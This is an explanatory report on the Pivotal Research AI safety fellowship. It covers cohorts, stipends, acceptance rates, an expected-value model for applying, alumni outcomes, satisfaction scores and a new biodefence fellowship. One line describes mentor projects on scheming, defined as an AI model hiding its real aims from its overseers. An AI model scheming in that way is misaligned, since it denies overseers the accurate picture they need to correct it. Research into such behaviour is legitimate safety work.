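GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* also lists exchanging access for common safety standards as a possible motive for sharing. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* objects that a strategy built around American interests could further concentrate power and leave poorer countries with little independence or influence. Justen also supported sharing for reasons of equality, but the strategic case gives the United States little reason to help countries that have nothing it wants.

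The remaining project examined how Chinese-language media covered *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which American and Chinese developers race towards superhuman AI. The *Pivotal Research* page on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, includes the study, and Räuker commented on a draft, but the study doesn't credit the fellowship. It concentrates on reactions from 4 to 7 April 2025, and the fifth cohort finished on 4 April, so most of the work must have come after the nine-week fellowship ended.

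The two researchers searched news sites, forums, video platforms and blogs and analysed nine items. Many left out China's part in the story. An article on two mainstream news platforms, for example, reproduced the scenario's timeline without any of the events involving China. Some personal blogs kept those events. The *AI 2027* website remained accessible in China, so the researchers thought writers had probably censored themselves. They suggested that tighter control over such discussion in future might be a sign that the government had begun to treat AGI as a security priority.

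Nine items from a few days can't establish how Chinese media treat the subject in general, and most had very small audiences. The main exception was a discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, which had about 155,000 views. Many users there openly criticised the scenario's portrayal of China. A later study covered more than 60 mainland sources on four Western essays, including *AI 2027*. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, the AI Frontiers article on the study, also found that coverage often avoided competition between the United States and China, but described many of the summaries as urgent and credible.

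## Pivotal's fellowships in 2026

Pivotal ran the seventh cohort of its main fellowship from 9 February to 10 April 2026 and the eighth from 29 June to 28 August. It started a separate biodefence fellowship on 3 August, which overlapped with the eighth cohort for four weeks. If both programmes filled their places, Pivotal would have had about 45 fellows in its London office during those weeks.

### The main fellowship

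*Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*, by Tobias Häberli, Tilman Räuker and colleagues (2026), describes a planned summer cohort of about 25 fellows. Each fellow would meet weekly with a mentor and separately with a research manager, who helps with scope, obstacles and career plans. Most fellows write a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages and keep ownership of it.

Mentors for the winter cohort included Julian Stastny of Redwood Research, who offered projects on scheming, in which an AI model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) offered projects on how superintelligent AI could change the balance of power between countries.

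Ordinary fellows received £6,000 and senior fellows £8,000, up from £5,000 for everyone in 2025. Pivotal also covered travel, computing costs and weekday lunches and dinners, and paid £2,000 towards housing for fellows who did not live in London. The ordinary stipend comes to £667 a week, or £889 with the housing money. LASR Labs, which works from the same office, pays £15,000 for 13 weeks, or about £1,150 a week, according to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026).

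Räuker and Häberli still led the organisation. BlueDot Impact listed both as co-directors on *Inside Pivotal*, its page for an online information session before the winter cohort, and gave Räuker the same title for a second session that spring. James Nicholas Bryant and a colleague who signs as Ariel co-wrote the April announcement, but their roles are unclear. Pivotal was also hiring research managers for AI safety and biodefence.

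### Getting in

Anyone aged 18 or over could apply. Past fellows had ranged from first-year undergraduates to experienced professionals without degrees. The summer 2026 process had four stages:

1. The applicant filled in a main form, which took most people under an hour, and a further section for each mentor, which took 15 to 30 minutes.
2. Shortlisted applicants did a short video interview.
3. They completed a work task specific to the mentor.
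4. They had a personal interview.

Applications closed on 3 May and Pivotal promised decisions by 22 May, so it had 19 days for everything after the form.

Pivotal typically accepts about 3% of applicants, while CHERI accepted 26% in 2022 (21 of about 80). With 25 places, a 3% rate implies roughly 830 applications, about ten times as many as in 2022, for a cohort that is only slightly larger.

This fall in the acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that Pivotal selects better than CHERI did. Suppose 300 people with a realistic chance apply for 25 places, so the programme accepts 8%. If another 530 people with no chance also apply, the rate drops to 3%, but the same 25 people get in.

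Pivotal has also worked to attract applications by shortening the form and raising its reward for recommending a successful candidate from $100 in autumn 2024 to $1,000 in 2026. Many people also apply to several fellowships at once, which lowers the acceptance rate at each without adding anyone to the field. Larkin cites an estimated acceptance rate of 3% to 10% for selective full-time programmes in AI safety, so Pivotal's rate is low but not exceptional. CERI already accepted only 4% of applicants in 2022.

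A bigger pool probably contains more strong candidates, but that doesn't show that Pivotal can identify them. The best evidence that it can would be if applicants who scored higher during selection went on to do better research.

### The expected value of an application

Pivotal worried that such a low rate would discourage people who had a good chance. Before the November 2025 deadline for the winter cohort, it published *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship*, which treats an application as a bet. The expected value of applying is

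$$EV = P\,(V_F + V_I - V_C) + V_{\text{info}} - C,$$

where

- $P$ is the applicant's chance of getting in,
- $V_F$ is the stipend plus about £1,500 for travel, accommodation and meals,
- $V_I$ is the value the applicant puts on everything else, such as contacts, mentorship and doing good,
- $V_C$ is what the applicant would earn or achieve otherwise,
- $V_{\text{info}}$ is the value of what the applicant learns by applying, which Pivotal sets at £10, and
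- $C$ is the cost of the time spent on the application.

One of the post's examples is an undergraduate with a 2% chance, who values the intangible benefits at £8,000 and would otherwise earn £3,000 from part-time work. The application takes four hours, at £20 an hour. This gives

$$0.02 \times (7{,}500 + 8{,}000 - 3{,}000) + 10 - 80 = 180.$$

The student should apply, since the expected gain is £180, even though 98 times out of 100 the result is a loss of £70.

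It is less clear whether applying is worthwhile for people with good jobs. The post's other example is a professional with a 10% chance of getting a place, who would give up £16,000 in income and values the intangible benefits at £10,000. If the application takes three hours, valued at £60 each, applying has an expected loss of £20 for an ordinary place and an expected gain of £180 for a senior one. If it takes only two hours, even applying for an ordinary place has an expected gain of £40.

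A reader who had felt discouraged by low acceptance rates replied that there was more reason to be discouraged than the post suggested. One objection was that the alternative also has intangible value. If the undergraduate's part-time job brought £8,000 worth of experience and contacts, the expected gain from applying would shrink to £20. The post's author agreed, but had assumed most people would subtract this value themselves.

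The reader also suspected that a few applicants are likely to succeed and most have almost no chance, which would make the average rate a poor guide for most people. But misjudging the chance would cost the undergraduate little, because they break even at about 0.6%. A student who believed the chance was 2% when it was really 0.5% would lose only £7.50 on average.

Another objection was that many applicants would otherwise spend the time applying elsewhere. The author answered that the fellowship takes over 100 times as many hours as the application, so what someone would otherwise do during those nine weeks matters much more. This overstates the difference, because applicants give up the nine weeks only if accepted. With a 3% chance of acceptance, an applicant's expected hours in the fellowship are about three times the hours spent applying.

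The formula also leaves out the total time people spend applying. At three hours each, 830 applicants spend about 2,500 hours, more than a quarter of the 9,000 hours that 25 fellows work in nine 40-hour weeks. Pivotal said it noticed this because of its work on the calculator, and it shortened the application form for the summer round partly for that reason.

In the comments on *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship*, a reader asked whether fellowships were getting more competitive. The author guessed that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes had stayed about the same for two years because the number of places had grown along with interest. Pivotal went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. The author thought the best applicants had probably become more exceptional, while the standard for admission had barely changed.

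### Where fellows went next

By April 2026, Pivotal counted 129 alumni from seven cohorts, including those from the CHERI years. Of these, 74 were in the 2022, 2024 and 2025 cohorts. If the winter 2026 cohort had about 25 fellows, the 2021 and 2023 cohorts had about 30 in total.

Häberli and colleagues list places where alumni have worked, including the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI models), Google DeepMind, the research organisations GovAI and IAPS, and the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. They also name SaferAI, Timaeus, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Anthropic's fellowship. A few alumni founded organisations, including PRISM Evals, Catalyze Impact and Moirai, and others began doctorates at Oxford, Stanford, EPFL in Lausanne and Max Planck.

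These are the kinds of jobs the fellowship is meant to lead to, and the list is more specific than CHERI's claims in early 2024, but it still gives no numbers. If one person went to each named place, that would be 16 of the 129, or 12%, though the real share could be far higher. The list also mixes permanent jobs with further training. Anthropic's fellowship is temporary, and BlueDot Impact includes MATS among the places fellows went.

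Nearly half of the alumni had finished within about a year of the April announcement, so many of their careers had hardly begun. A useful count would give the share of each cohort, including people Pivotal could no longer reach, who were working on existential risk one, two and three years later.

### How many fellows received extensions

After the nine weeks, fellows with strong projects could get up to six more months of funding, mentorship and office space.

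Sources disagree about how common extensions were. Häberli and Räuker (2025) wrote in *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* that about 70% of recent fellows had continued on an extension. Harvard FAS (Faculty of Arts and Sciences) Career Services advertised the same round but gave the figure as 70% of the fellows who had applied for an extension.

The difference could be large. If only half of a cohort applied and 70% of them succeeded, 35% of all fellows would have continued.

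In April 2026 Pivotal gave an acceptance rate of about 90% for its latest cohort, which is probably a share of those who applied. *Pivotal AI Safety Research Fellowship 2026 (Stipend available)* (Ogar, 2026) gives a range of 70% to 90% of those who applied, across recent cohorts. Without the number who applied to continue, we can't calculate the share of all fellows who did.

Even a firm figure for the extension rate would be hard to interpret. Pivotal decides who gets an extension, so the rate partly depends on its funding and how strict it is. Fellows who already have a job lined up may not apply. Extensions probably lead to more finished research, but they are a poor measure of career success.

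### Satisfaction scores

| | 2024 cohort | Figures given in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating out of 10 | 9.17 (value) | 8.8 (quality) |
| Likelihood of recommending, out of 10 | 9.33 | 9.1 |
| Net promoter score | 88 | 64 |

The net promoter score comes from asking people how likely they are to recommend something, on a scale from 0 to 10. It is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below, so it can range from −100 to 100. Answers of 7 or 8 count only towards the total number of responses.

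This makes the score volatile in small groups. If one of 12 people changes an answer from 9 to 8, the average falls by less than 0.1, but the net promoter score falls by 8 points. A group of 25 would score 64 if 16 answered 9 or 10 and the other nine answered 7 or 8, so a score of 64 doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was unhappy.

The drop from 88 to 64 is therefore less alarming than it looks. If about 12 people answered in 2024 and 25 in 2026, the standard error of the difference would be about 13 points, so the drop could be chance. It's also unclear whether the 2026 figures cover one cohort or several, and rating a programme's quality is not quite the same as rating its value.

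If the 2024 fellows gave whole-number ratings, the average could be 9.17 only if 6 or 12 of the 15 fellows answered. Neither number of responses can produce a net promoter score of 88, so Pivotal may have calculated that score from a different set of answers.

Häberli and colleagues warned against giving the scores too much weight, because a programme can easily game them and they don't measure the impact of the research. Fellows know whether the support was good and the office was pleasant, but they can't easily tell whether they would have done equally good work elsewhere. The scores are decent evidence that most fellows since 2024 have liked the programme.

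### The Frontier Biodefense Fellowship

The biodefence fellowship ran from 3 August to 2 October 2026 and brought back a subject Pivotal had dropped in 2025. It had the same length, stipends and weekly meetings as the main programme, but extensions lasted at most two months. Pivotal planned for at least 20 fellows and welcomed people with no background in biology. It wanted both researchers and people who could run projects, since much of the work involves engineering, supply and policy.

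Pivotal uses "biodefence" mainly for systems that protect people once prevention has failed, such as detection, protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and medical treatments. Its argument for the fellowship has four parts:

1. The worst biological risks come mostly from engineered pathogens, and AI may be increasing them by helping people who previously lacked the skills.
2. Prevention is worth strengthening but can't be enough alone, because it has to succeed every time and many defences take too long to build after it fails.
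3. Defence is feasible, because there are many possible pathogens but only a few ways for them to enter the body. It is also neglected.
4. The ability to do harm may arrive before large-scale defences do. Pivotal expects this dangerous period to fall somewhere in the next 3 to 15 years.

The second and third parts seem the strongest. Protective equipment can work against a disease that nobody predicted, and countries have to stockpile it in advance. The first part depends partly on how much AI helps attackers. Pivotal cited a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which people with access to one of its models wrote much better plans than people with only the internet, but a better plan does not show that someone could carry it out. Pivotal acknowledged that AI might help defenders substantially before it helps attackers, which would make the matter less urgent.

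To show how neglected the field is, Pivotal cited an estimate by Chris Bakerlee that about 160 people work full-time on existential risks from biology. It added that perhaps fewer than 30 of them work on layered defences of this kind. Twenty fellows working for nine weeks do about an eighth of the work those 30 people do in a year. The larger benefit would come from fellows who stay in the field.

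Mentoring also takes time from people already in the field. Pivotal named 17 mentors, from organisations such as Blueprint Biosecurity and SecureBio, but was unsure whether there would be enough for large cohorts in future. One mentor worked at Coefficient Giving, Pivotal's funder, so fellows had a direct link to a likely funder of their later work. Pivotal also drew much of its argument from Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, so the funder's support is not independent evidence that the argument is right.

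It is unclear how the first cohort went. Fellows on a full extension would have worked until about the start of December 2026, so it is early to expect many finished projects.

### Fifteen weeks in 2027

The next main fellowship starts in London on 18 January 2027 and lasts about 15 weeks, two-thirds longer than before. Pivotal's core programme used to be shorter than those of ERA (10 weeks), MATS (12) and LASR Labs (13), according to Larkin's figures, and will now be longer than all three. ERA's next fellowship starts on the same day and MATS's a day later, so applicants with more than one offer will have to choose.

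Pivotal's reasons for the change are unclear, but the extensions suggest one. If most fellows need more than nine weeks to finish, a longer core programme lets them plan a larger project from the start without applying for more time halfway through. Fellows whose projects start slowly, and who might not have qualified for an extension before, also get more time to recover.

However, a longer programme is harder to fit around a job or a degree. The professional in Pivotal's example, who gave up £16,000 over nine weeks, would give up about £26,700 over 15. Unless the stipend or the other benefits also rose, accepting a place would leave this person about £9,200 worse off, so they should not apply, whatever their chance of getting in.
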